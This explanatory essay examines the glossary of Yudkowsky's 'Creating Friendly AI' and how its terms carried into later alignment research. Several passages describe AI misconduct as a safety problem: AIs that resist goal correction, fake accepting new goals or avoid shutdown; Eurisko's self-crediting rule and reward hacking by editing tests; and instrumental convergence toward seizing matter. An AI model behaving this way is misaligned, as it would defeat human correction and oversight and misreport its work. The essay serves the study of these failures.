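# The Glossary of Yudkowsky's Creating Friendly AI (2001) and What Became of Its Terms

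## What is the glossary, and what does it contain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI, 2001) is a near-book-length design for an artificial intelligence that would be benevolent toward people and stay so after becoming far more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to speed up the arrival of AI. It has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. CFAI deals with the architecture of friendly goal systems, according to the summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It left the question of how to build the intelligence itself to a companion document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI). Yudkowsky thought that the exact list of good goals mattered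 less than an AI able to learn and correct them.

CFAI ends with a glossary of about 156 terms. Some are Yudkowsky's names for parts of his design, but a great many originated elsewhere.

### Origin and versions

CFAI began as a digression from another paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI". In September 2000 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he was taking a little time off from that paper to write a small subpaper on Friendly AI. When he announced a draft the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), the subpaper was 740 kilobytes and the rest of the parent paper was 360. On 18 May he split them into two papers, GISAI and CFAI. Version 1.0 of CFAI followed on 15 June 2001. It was 909 kilobytes, nearly five times the size of a draft from that January.

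Yudkowsky was still renaming terms in those last weeks. The April table of contents has a chapter on "causal rewrite semantics", which had become "causal validity semantics" by June, and on 10 June he changed "Friendly goal systems" to "Friendship structure". The April contents also include an FAQ but no glossary, and his version notes don't record when he added the glossary. A few entries look as if he first wrote them for the companion document, GISAI. Under "intelligence", for instance, he writes that the nature of intelligence "is the subject of this whole web page", which is true of GISAI but not of CFAI.

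Readers today mostly encounter CFAI as a 278-page PDF, typeset later from the original web pages. In a forum post, *New SI publications design*, the Singularity Institute sought volunteers to move its older, inconsistently formatted publications into a common template. One item in the PDF's bibliography was accessed in November 2012. The next month, in the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute's staff announced that it would change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought the institute's annual conference. Since the PDF has the new name on its title page, it can't have taken its present form before 2013. About ten years after CFAI's publication, a reader came across the web version and, in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, described it as dated and full of dead links and asked whether it was worth reading. Someone else replied that it had got them interested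 in Yudkowsky's writing only a year or two earlier.

### How the glossary works

The glossary fills pages 230 to 276, about a sixth of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky marked glossary words in the text, and in the preface he invited readers to look up concepts before reaching the full discussion, or to browse the entries as a break from straight reading. The glossary has 158 entries, but the index at the front lists only 156 because it omits "search trees" and "ver" (a pronoun).

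Fifty-three of the indexed terms have a pointer to the section of CFAI that defines them, and eleven have a pointer to GISAI. The remaining 92 have neither. The entries vary widely in length. The entry for "kilo" is one line, while the entry for "sexual selection" includes a page-long story about an imaginary species called the tailbird. "Bayesian prior before affirmation" has a pointer but no definition.

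The order is alphabetical, more or less. Sorted by subject, the index breaks down roughly like this, though a few words could sit in more than one row:

| Subject | Headwords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness, goals and safeguards | 60 | supergoal (something wanted for itself), failure of Friendliness, wisdom tournament |
| Building an AI (terms from GISAI) | 11 | seed AI, sensory modality, reflection |
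| Levels of mind and future technology | 17 | superintelligence, upload (a human mind moved into a computer), computronium (matter rearranged into an optimal computer) |
| Computing, mathematics, physics and units | 26 | scalar, latency, Bayesian Probability Theorem, giga |
| Evolution and the brain | 7 | selection pressure, conspecific, cytoarchitecture |
| Philosophy and reasoning | 17 | qualia, ontology, counterfactual, observer-biased |
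| Books, people and machines | 10 | *Gödel, Escher, Bach*; Kasparov; Deep Blue |
| Language, slang and pronouns | 8 | grok, iff, e.g., ve |

The top two rows, which are closest to a theory of AI, hold 71 words, a bit under half. Among the rest, several general-science entries contain steps of the argument, though "e.g." is probably padding.

One of the glossary's evolutionary terms is "complex functional adaptation", which Yudkowsky defines as a trait made of several interacting parts that perform a function together. Evolution can't produce such a trait in one mutation, so it builds the parts up over many generations. Each new part spreads only if it gives a reliable advantage in the environment, which includes the genes already common in the population. He argues that selfishness and the urge to retaliate are both elaborate products of a particular history, so an AI without that history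 has no reason to have them. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), says such machinery will no more appear by itself in source code than pepperoni pizza will start growing on palm trees. In his FAQ, Yudkowsky responded to the objection that people might have to evolve AIs instead of writing them. He wrote that he didn't plan to use evolution, and that even controlled evolution would produce the human instinct only if it duplicated the exotic selection pressure behind it.

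The entry on the "Bayesian Probability Theorem", Yudkowsky's name for Bayes' theorem, works through a medical example. Suppose 1% of people have a cancer, and a test misses 2% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the cancer and 98 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 990 test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 9% chance (98 in 1,088) of having the cancer, though people tend to guess 90%. Yudkowsky needed the theorem because his AI would weigh its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence, like a test result.

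The glossary's unit prefixes are useful for reading its entries on nanotechnology (building objects to atomic specification), which are full of large numbers. Yudkowsky cites a one-kilogram mechanical computer from the engineer K. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems*, with 10¹² processors that each perform 10⁹ operations a second, for a total of 10²¹. He estimates 10¹⁷ operations a second for the human brain. He was in a hurry to develop AI, and called nanotechnology its "deadline", because molecular factories able to copy themselves in under an hour would make terrible weapons.

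Yudkowsky was fairly open about borrowing terms. "Grok", to understand something completely, is hacker slang from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. He took the pronouns "ve", "ver" and "vis", which he used for AIs throughout and apologized for twice, from Greg Egan's novel *Distress*. "Reductholism", the habit of looking at both the parts and the whole, is Douglas Hofstadter's term. Yudkowsky recalled hearing of the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In this scenario, an AI told to solve a mathematics problem turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky rarely marked a term as his own, so its presence in the glossary is not evidence that he coined it.

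### Friendly AI and Friendliness

The glossary gives "Friendly AI" three senses. It can mean the field of study concerned with AI systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, once those systems are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. It can also mean an AI designed to be Friendly, or an AI that is currently Friendly. Yudkowsky separates the last two senses because a well-designed AI can still go wrong. His worst case is a "catastrophic failure of Friendliness", an error that makes the AI stop wanting to be Friendly and disables the mechanisms for recovering from errors.

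Yudkowsky wrote that he chose the name "Friendly AI", which the field later replaced with "AI alignment", to avoid implying any particular internal solution, such as copying the human instinct for friendship. Any method would count if it produced behavior a human would call friendly. But he adds that within CFAI, an AI designed to be Friendly means one with the features CFAI describes, and his entry for "unFriendly" covers any AI built without Friendly AI design principles. An AI built without those principles that still behaved in a friendly way would therefore be Friendly by one entry and unFriendly by another.

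"Friendliness" means the actions and results that a human would view as benevolent, which the design is meant to produce. Yudkowsky called the design itself, with all its subsystems, "Friendship". The entry for Friendliness opens with the word "Intuitively" and gives no formal definition, but it does list what such an AI would do. The AI would do what a person asks, provided the request hurts nobody else or concerns only that person's own body and property, and it would cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration. In the main text, Yudkowsky calls this "volition-based Friendliness", and his snap summary of it is "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He meant that summary for fellow humans, not as something to program into an AI.

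Relying on volition settles some cases quickly. For example, a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient, at the patient's informed request, need not be unfriendly. Other cases are still hard. Yudkowsky took one from another Egan novel, *Diaspora*, where nobody may intervene in a citizen's mind without consent. A citizen who goes mad may then suffer for thousands of subjective years, too damaged to authorize help. Yudkowsky quoted the passage and filled it with bracketed questions, such as how consent was defined and whether the citizen could have authorized help in advance. He regarded such puzzles as fine details that a good enough AI would have to be able to work out.

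The glossary defines two ideals of Friendliness. A "perfectly Friendly AI" never makes a mistake and always takes the most Friendly action. A "truly perfect Friendly AI" does so even if its programmers told it to do something else, because its grasp of ethics has become more trustworthy than theirs. Yudkowsky presented both as ideals to reason with before making any engineering compromises, but the ambition behind the second, an AI that recovers from its makers' moral errors, runs through the whole design.

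### From prehuman AI to superintelligence

CFAI defines a series of terms for how capable a mind is. The lowest is "prehuman AI", usually an infantlike system or a tool, possibly with whole faculties missing. An "infrahuman AI" is fairly mature and has general cognition, but is still well below human level. A "near-human AI" is slightly above or below human level, or above in some abilities and below in others, and can deal with humans as an equal. "Human-equivalence" is a threshold of competence in some domain, though Yudkowsky admitted that the term was ambiguous and arguable.

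Above that threshold, the terms have weak and strong forms. "Transhuman" means substantially beyond human ability. Weak transhumanity is a gap like the one between Einstein and an average person, while strong transhumanity is a gap like the one between a human and a chimpanzee. "Superintelligence" means enormously beyond human ability. Its weak form is human thought run at vastly higher speed, and its strong form is again a gap like the one between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a dog, or a possibly a rock". Strong transhumanity and strong superintelligence therefore overlap, and the entries don't define a boundary between them.

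Yudkowsky also gave a numerical scale whose source he couldn't remember. On that scale, a transhuman mind has three or four times a human's computing capacity, a superintelligence has a hundred or a thousand times, and a "Power" (a term from the novelist Vernor Vinge) has billions or trillions of times the capacity of everyone on Earth combined. He pointed out that Drexler's desktop machine would already be enough for superintelligence by this measure, since by Yudkowsky's figures it has ten thousand times the capacity of a brain. Computing capacity is a crude stand-in for intelligence, and the chimpanzee comparison is instead about a difference in the kind of thoughts a mind can have.

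### Seed AI and hard takeoff

The glossary defines a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. In a mailing-list reply headed *Re: AI* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented the term. He described an AI that understands and rewrites its own source code, then uses the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again. In his description, the loop stops when the AI exhausts its hardware or becomes able to create nanotechnology. He cited as a precedent Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, whose rules could modify other rules, including the ones doing the modifying. He called it in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though it lacked general intelligence.

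In a "hard takeoff", the loop runs so fast that a mind passes from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence within days or hours. (In the body of CFAI the range is "weeks or hours".) Near-human AIs would then exist very briefly, if at all, leaving little time to study one and fix it.

Yudkowsky designed around this scenario because he thought it was the most likely one, and because he thought it was the right one to plan for even if it was unlikely. He compared the problem to building a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. For Friendly AI, cautious engineering meant assuming that the AI would change its own architecture quickly and without human help, that it would gain overwhelming physical power, and that its makers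 had to avoid even a single unrecoverable error along the way. Someone who doubts the forecast can still accept the second reason, at least if the added precautions take little extra effort. Yudkowsky expected that they would, and he conceded that some assumptions are so pessimistic that they make the problem impossible.

Self-modification also changes what it takes to correct a mistake. In his notice *friendly ai now open for commentary*, which the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, published before the launch, Yudkowsky promised a design that would survive both the AI's rewriting of its own goals and the end of its dependence on humans. *What is Friendly AI?* illustrates the difficulty with a self-modifying AI in a car factory whose one absolute goal is to paint cars green. The factory decides that it wants red cars. The AI predicts that a new goal would lead it to paint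 the cars red, which is a worse outcome by its current goal, so it resists the change. It resists just as much if the programmers try to make its goals more open to correction in general. An infantlike AI's resistance would probably fail, but a superintelligence's would succeed, so the programmers had to build in the willingness to accept correction before any takeoff began.

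## How did the glossary's terms describe a Friendly goal system?

The goal terms in CFAI build on one another, starting from the ordinary difference between ends and means.

### Supergoals, subgoals and desirability

A supergoal is something an AI wants for its own sake. A subgoal is something it wants only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to something else it wants. In Yudkowsky's glossary example, an AI wants a wet sponge, so putting a dry sponge in water is a "child goal" and the wet sponge is its "parent goal". The terms describe how two goals relate, so the same goal can be both a parent and a child. The wet sponge, for example, is probably a means to something else, such as a clean table. Subgoals depend entirely on beliefs, so a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

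"Desirability" starts at the supergoals and flows backward along predictions to decisions, where the AI takes the most desirable action. In one of Yudkowsky's worked examples, taking an action has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to that action inherits 83% of the difference, or 12.29. If the goal behind the action then becomes less desirable, reducing the value of taking the action to 19, the event's desirability automatically drops to 8.35. Yudkowsky didn't think a real mind would need such exact figures.

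An action can achieve a subgoal without being desirable, because it may not lead to the supergoal. Fetching a block usually helps someone build a tower, but pulling out the bottom block to use as the capstone does not. CFAI calls this kind of error a "subgoal stomp". An AI that traces its predictions all the way to the supergoal will assign no desirability to pulling out that block, which is why Yudkowsky suggested "leads-to-supergoal-ness" as a better translation of "desirability".

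A "cleanly causal goal system" contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs, and a subgoal is only a belief about what leads to what. Friendliness is the only supergoal. Suppose the programmers want a young AI to spend its time improving itself instead of helping whoever is nearby. Yudkowsky wanted them to give the AI their reason for this, which is that a more capable Friendly AI could help more people later, rather than make self-improvement a second supergoal that outweighs Friendliness. The AI would then stop improving itself if doing so no longer helped anyone, whereas it would continue if self-improvement were a supergoal.

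### Why a fixed goal resists correction

In a clean system, a mistake in the supergoal spreads to everything below it. Yudkowsky considered programmer error nearly certain, and he divided the problem of Friendly AI into three parts with that in mind. "Friendship content" is the knowledge an AI uses to make good decisions. "Friendship acquisition" is its ability to learn, check and correct that content, and "Friendship structure" is whatever gives it the goal of doing so. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but anyone building an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness would first have to solve the general problem of learning. Structure was therefore the part specific to Friendly AI. He suggested that with acquisition and structure in place, someone answering the AI's moral questions on gut instinct might produce the same AI that an expert would, though he stressed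 the "might".

A Friendly goal system needs structure because of the problem with the car factory that insists on green paint. In CFAI, an AI whose three supergoals are all correct by definition has a reason to stop its programmers from deleting one, because it will still serve all three if it stops them and only two if it doesn't. Yudkowsky noted that the AI might change its goals if its programmers credibly threatened to destroy it otherwise, but that it would do even better by pretending to change them.

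One might try to patch a fixed goal by adding a higher goal of keeping the programmers satisfied. Yudkowsky wrote comic scenes about such patches, in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. With a fixed goal, the AI ignores his objections because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. With the patch, it gives up on the copies but plans to rewire his brain so that any goal system will satisfy him. In a third version, it accepts the correction for the right reasons, but it has already transformed the Midwest by the time he finishes explaining. In the last scene, it asks before acting, because it remembers having been wrong about its goals before and judges that a ten-second delay would be a much smaller loss than the Midwest.

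### Supergoals as hypotheses

Yudkowsky's solution was "external reference semantics", which he summed up as "The map is not the territory." He wanted the AI to aim at something outside itself, which its current description of Friendliness only approximates. CFAI calls that description "probabilistic supergoal content", a set of hypotheses that can be wrong. When the programmers tell the AI something, which CFAI calls an "affirmation", the AI treats their statement as evidence about which hypotheses are right. If the AI instead aimed at whatever its concept of Friendliness contained, it could succeed by swapping in something easier, a form of what CFAI calls wireheading. Aiming at one particular description would prevent that swap, but the AI would then defend the description against its programmers as well.

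Here is an invented illustration. A medical AI gives a 50% chance to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, Friendliness means always asking patients before treating them. Under the second, it means treating them whenever that would help. The AI expects its programmers to say "always ask" with probability 0.9 if the first is true and 0.2 if the second is true. If they do say it, Bayes' theorem gives the first hypothesis a probability of

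(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%.

The AI also has a reason to want to hear from its programmers. If it acts without listening, it has a 50% chance of following the right hypothesis. If it listens and follows the likelier one, its chance is 85% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8). An AI with the fixed goal of treating people whenever that would help could understand the same sentence, but it would learn only that its programmers disagree with its goal and may try to change it, which is a reason to stop them.

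Yudkowsky's own figures for an affirmation are more lopsided. In his example, an AI initially gives a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to say that curiosity does so in 90% of the cases where this is true, but in only one in 10,000 of the cases where it is false. Hearing the statement therefore raises its belief from 10% to 99.9%, mainly because the AI would hardly ever hear the statement if it were false. Silence can also be evidence. If the programmers usually speak up about unFriendly plans, their silence about a plan raises the AI's estimate that it is Friendly from 90% to about 95%.

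The AI's doubt about its description of Friendliness keeps it open to correction. If an outcome has a 90% chance of matching the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the outcome has an 81% chance of being Friendly. In most choices this doubt cancels out because it affects all the options about equally. It doesn't cancel out when an action would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would lose its chance to learn what the description is missing. Yudkowsky called the missing part the "currently unknown supergoal content", and wanted the AI's willingness to be corrected to come from this content, not from a separate command to obey.

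He also warned that attaching numbers to goals isn't enough. If typing a sentence raises the "probability" of a goal, but the AI doesn't treat the sentence as evidence about anything outside itself, then the number only measures the goal's strength. The AI's real supergoal will probably be whatever signal adjusts the numbers. CFAI describes how an AI that understands the difference should behave, but gives no algorithm for producing that understanding.

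### Why believe the programmers?

An AI built this way trusts its programmers partly because they told it they were trustworthy. Yudkowsky conceded that this was circular, but replied that the AI can test their reliability. If the programmers make 100 statements with 95% confidence, about 95 should turn out to be true. If one in five of their "99% certain" statements is wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "80%". This reply is convincing for claims about curiosity, which the AI can check by being curious, but weaker for claims about right and wrong, which a young AI can check against little except more statements from the same people.

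The programmers also can't make the AI trust them by insisting on it. If the AI has independent reasons to think there is a 0.2% chance that they overstate everything, its trust will stay at or below 99.8% whatever they say. Writing the trust into the source code wouldn't help, since the AI would eventually realize who wrote it. The worst case is a deliberate lie about something basic. An honest mistake on one subject is only weak evidence of mistakes on others, but someone who lies once may have lied about everything connected with the lie, including their own honesty. Discovering such a lie could start a "philosophical crisis", in which an AI discovers something that undermines most of what its programmers taught it. Such a crisis resembles a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, except that the AI's reasoning is sound.

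Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn the causes of the programmers' moral opinions, which he called "shapers", as well as the opinions themselves. He imagined programmers telling a traffic-control AI, one vehicle at a time, that each vehicle should travel at 40 miles per hour. If something stops them before they get to vehicle 4,145, the AI will probably guess 40 miles per hour for that vehicle too, because thousands of identical instructions suggest a common cause.

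Most people would immediately reject a proposal that an AI give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p", because they see no reason for it. If pressed, they might appeal to the principle that everyone counts equally. Yudkowsky found a more basic habit of mind behind that principle, "moral symmetry", which requires an exceptional reason for exceptional treatment. The principle and the habit are both shapers. Shapers can support or discredit one another, and an AI that learned them could correct its teachers. CFAI describes a planet whose political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI taught by one faction could trace the rule back to that wish, look up which side is safer, and drop the rule if its teachers had the facts wrong.

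"Anchors" deal with reasons that the programmers can't fully state. A programmer may be confident that something is bad but argue for it poorly. Without an anchor, the AI would drop the prohibition as soon as it refuted the argument. With a negative anchor, it would suspect that a better reason existed and look for it. An anchor points to whatever was actually going on in the programmer's head at the time, a physical fact that a sufficiently advanced AI could in theory discover with a brain scan. Yudkowsky warned against attaching maximum-strength anchors to every frightening possibility, because the AI would correctly conclude that the programmers were nervous and, if it thought the nervousness was misplaced, would discount all the anchors together.

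Shapers help determine what the AI should want. They are not extra supergoals, so it makes no sense for the AI to rearrange the world, or a programmer's brain, to "satisfy" one. Yudkowsky hoped this distinction would rule out the brain-rewiring AI of his comic scene. But he admitted that useful reasoning about shapers takes a lot of intelligence. A young AI's guesses might be worthless, and might still be worthless when a hard takeoff first became possible. So the part of the design meant to make the AI less dependent on its programmers might not be working when it was first needed.

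### What if the whole design is mistaken?

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could recover even if external references and shapers turned out to be bad ideas. If someone later wrote a better document called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a different philosophy, the AI should be able to rebuild itself to follow it. "Causal validity semantics" was supposed to make this possible. The AI would model itself as the product of a chain of causes that runs from its programmers' intentions through their keystrokes to its code, with errors possible at any point.

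Typing errors are the simplest case of what causal validity semantics was meant to correct. Someone who sets out to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly" deletes the "q", because it didn't come from the plan. Yudkowsky called the "q" an "extraneous cause", and he put bugs, stray radiation that flips a bit in memory, and the programmers' own bad reasoning in the same category. The AI should work out what would have happened without the error and rewrite itself to match. He proposed that the programmers teach this in stages, first correcting their spelling in front of the AI, then their factual mistakes, and much later discussing their philosophy with it. In principle they could tell the AI that causal validity semantics had itself been a mistake, and it would remove the feature.

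To decide which causes to keep, the AI needs some idea of what makes a cause valid. Yudkowsky started with the "rule of derivative validity", under which an effect can't have greater validity than its cause. The rule helps catch certain errors. For example, an AI that concludes that human morality is worthless should notice that its own sense of purpose came from humans, so the conclusion undermines that purpose too. But tracing causes back far enough undermines everything under this rule. Before life began there were presumably no valid causes, so at some point a valid effect must have had an invalid cause. Yudkowsky called the rule both "enormously powerful" and "fundamentally flawed", and pointed out that if it invalidates everything, it also invalidates itself.

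Yudkowsky's solution was "renormalization", in which the system as a whole judges each of its parts and its own history. No principle may justify itself. An arbitrary rule that got in would have to hold up when checked against many other principles, including one against arbitrary rules. Yudkowsky thought human philosophers do much the same when they use some of their beliefs to criticize others. His glossary entry on "objective morality" calls renormalization the proposed ultimate basis of Friendly AI, but the glossary has no entry for the word.

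The theory is also vaguest here. Yudkowsky accepted circular dependency and rejected circular logic, but he gave no test that a programmer could use to tell them apart. A consistent but terrible morality might also meet its own standards, and he agreed that the AI would need some correct content to start with. For its final values, he wanted the AI to rely on traits that almost all humans share. He imagined overlaying everyone's preferences, so that selfish ones, which each favor a different person, would mostly cancel out while altruistic ones would add up. A majority vote would settle the most basic disagreements about fairness. He didn't explain how to measure any of this. He described himself as "still slightly shaky" on where validity begins, and called his conclusion about renormalization "very tentative".

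### Later work on uncertain goals

Other researchers later studied AIs that learn what to value, though a resemblance to CFAI doesn't show that they got the idea there. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that has a probability distribution over different values and updates it as new information comes in. Armstrong calls this process "value selection"; it is also known as value loading or value learning. For the idea of using machine learning to teach an agent moral facts, the paper cites a 2011 work by Dewey, not CFAI. An agent that will get its future values from some process may have a motive to interfere with that process. The paper's title refers to this danger, which is close to the one in Yudkowsky's warning about signals.

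The idea is also central to the work of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its "assistance games", which grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. Its "off-switch game" models when such a machine would let a person turn it off. Accepting shutdown or correction is part of what researchers now call "corrigibility".

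MIRI thinks that uncertainty about values won't keep an AI deferring to its programmers. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents MIRI's article *Problem of fully updated deference* as a response to CHAI's agenda. The article starts with the best case for uncertainty. An AI thinks that one of three sets of values is correct and that humans know which. When it sees its programmers walking toward the shutdown button, it concludes that it has been pursuing the wrong set and lets them press the button. But the AI would do better to keep running, learn the right values by watching people, and then pursue them itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

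The medical AI above loses its reason to defer as it hears more statements. One statement of "always ask" raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 82%, and three independent statements raise it to about 99%. After that, another statement would hardly change what the AI does.

Making the AI's doubts permanent doesn't work either, according to *Problem of fully updated deference*. An AI that can't find out which values are correct will pursue whatever does best on average across them, so it behaves like an AI with a fixed goal. If the possibilities are paperclips and staples, it will prefer a universe filled half with each to anything humans are likely to do. It also has an incentive to resist if the programmers try to change the rule by which it learns values, because judged by its current rule, the new one would lead it to the wrong answer.

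How much this damages CFAI's design depends on whether the AI is looking for the right thing. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would eventually understand Friendliness better than its programmers did, not one that would defer to them permanently. If its search led to Friendliness, there would be no harm in its acting on the answer. MIRI's article likewise accepts that a reliable rule for learning human values would largely solve the problem, but it reports that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for one had quickly failed. The closest thing to such a rule was an informal suggestion based on coherent extrapolated volition, the 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

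If an AI is searching for the wrong thing, being uncertain about the answer doesn't help. It has to be able to doubt the search itself. Causal validity semantics was a 2001 attempt to make this possible. *Problem of fully updated deference* asks for a similar AI, one that expects its reasoning about its goals to be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, and that treats a human reaching for the off switch as a sign of this. This is difficult because the AI can learn from any specific evidence of error, and would then normally expect to be right. The article compares this to a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the man's situation, and the article suggests starting with them but doesn't offer a solution. It traces the problem to an analysis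 of one particular shutdown proposal and doesn't mention CFAI.

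## Which terms or ideas are still in use?

A glossary term counts as still in use if work on AI from 2025 or 2026 uses it in roughly the sense Yudkowsky gave it. An idea counts if researchers still discuss the same problem, even under another name. Few of the terms he coined are in common use, and he borrowed most of the ones that lasted. More of his ideas have survived, especially his descriptions of how an AI's goals can go wrong.

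### Superintelligence, hard takeoff and seed AI

"Superintelligence", which Yudkowsky borrowed, is probably the most widely used of these words today. Meta named the AI division it set up in 2025 Meta Superintelligence Labs. The meaning has shifted a little, as writers now often use the word for an AI that beats the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, which is closer to the glossary's "transhuman". Yudkowsky kept "superintelligence" for something much further beyond human intelligence. He thought "superintelligent AI" was a misnomer, because such a mind would resemble an AI no more than a human resembles an amoeba.

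People still say "hard takeoff", but they also say "fast takeoff", "intelligence explosion" (an older phrase from the mathematician I. J. Good) and "foom". "Foom" appears in the title of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book-length exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. The newer terms are looser than the glossary's definition of "days or hours", and some forecasters would call a takeoff lasting months fast.

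Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", which is now rare. A phrase from its definition, "recursive self-improvement", has mostly replaced it and is still a central topic. The likeliest reason is that "seed AI" names a program that understands and rewrites its own source code, and that design is no longer a central topic. Yudkowsky imagined giving the program a "codic cortex", a sense for code comparable to human vision, and he expected the loop of self-improvement to close when the mind could have invented its own design. Today's leading systems consist largely of numerical weights produced by training, not code that someone wrote line by line. When such a system helps to improve AI, it mainly writes training code and runs experiments, as a human researcher would.

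"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has replaced "human-equivalence". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines AGI as skill at intellectual tasks across at least the range that a human can manage, and calls "human-level AI" more ambiguous. Yudkowsky also considered "human-equivalence" ambiguous.

### Wireheading and reward hacking

"Wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy", people wire electrodes into the pleasure centers of their brains, and Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* deals with the same habit. Yudkowsky applied the word to an AI that replaces its goal with the indicator of success. His entry also covers any part of an AI's mind that cheats by assigning itself desirability.

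His real example was Lenat's program Eurisko, which gave each of its rules of thumb a score for worth. One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote for itself quickly reached nearly the maximum of 999, and Lenat's team couldn't see why. They eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules could also rewrite any safeguard against this, so the team sealed off a small part of the code. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible, and it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

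Yudkowsky called this "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He expected Lenat's fix to work on a young AI but not on one that could change anything about itself. He wanted the AI to treat any change to its own goal system as suspect, and to make none until it could predict the effects. Suppose an AI thinks that a subgoal has a 90% chance of leading to its parent goal. Overwriting the 90 with 100 would give that subgoal more time and resources, but these would be taken from other goals, so an AI that looks far enough ahead has no reason to do it. He gave a similar answer to the worry that an AI might simply "bliss out". The AI judges possible futures by its present goals, and it would miss those goals in a future where a counter reads "success" but nothing else has improved.

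That answer depends on its assumption about where an AI's goals come from. People often asked Yudkowsky whether an AI might come to find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness. He considered a version in which pulses of positive feedback strengthen the AI's thoughts about curiosity until those thoughts take over the goal system, and he dismissed it as a projection of human psychology. He wrote that the "strength" of a thought might not even make sense outside neural networks. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. His dismissal may have been right for the architecture he proposed, but it doesn't carry over to these systems.

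Researchers now usually speak of "reward hacking", which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. A coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests may edit the tests, or write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. "Reward tampering" is a narrower term for interfering with whatever computes the reward. Eurisko's rule comes close to that, since it falsified the records of which rules had made which discoveries. "Wireheading" is still in use, mostly for the extreme case in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal.

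### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

In Minsky's Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, an AI destroys the solar system to solve a mathematics problem. This is an extreme case of a "subgoal stomp", a phrase that was probably Yudkowsky's own. His everyday example of a subgoal stomp was putting on shoes before socks. Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen.

The AI might fail to look far enough ahead. A Friendly AI would be working on the problem because somebody had asked it to, and turning the solar system into a computer would kill that person. To make the AI notice this, Yudkowsky suggested crude alarms, such as checking how many grams of matter a plan would affect before deciding how carefully to think it through. He didn't find this version very frightening, because an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system should be intelligent enough to see the objection. Its programmers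 would also have seen many smaller mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory first.

Alternatively, the programmers might make solving the problem the AI's supergoal. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof so that somebody can read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. An AI given the goal without those reasons can't take them into account. Yet he noticed that people who worried about controlling AI kept proposing subtler versions of this design, because a goal that nothing can override feels safer than one that depends on context.

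The paperclip maximizer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, is better known today than Minsky's scenario. A paperclip maximizer always has a direct use for more matter, whereas Minsky's AI needs only a single finite proof and would use matter only for computing. His scenario is therefore arguably the better illustration of "instrumental convergence", the current name for the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means.

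CFAI already contains this idea under the name "convergent subgoals", though the phrase isn't a headword in the glossary. Yudkowsky argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to make sure the future contains a capable agent with the same goal. A different agent, such as one newly arrived from the star Aldebaran, would do equally well, but the AI's own survival is the simplest way to make sure that there is one. Turning human bodies into computing hardware is another convergent subgoal. The extra hardware might help only very slightly, but that is enough reason to convert them if nothing in the AI's goals counts against it.

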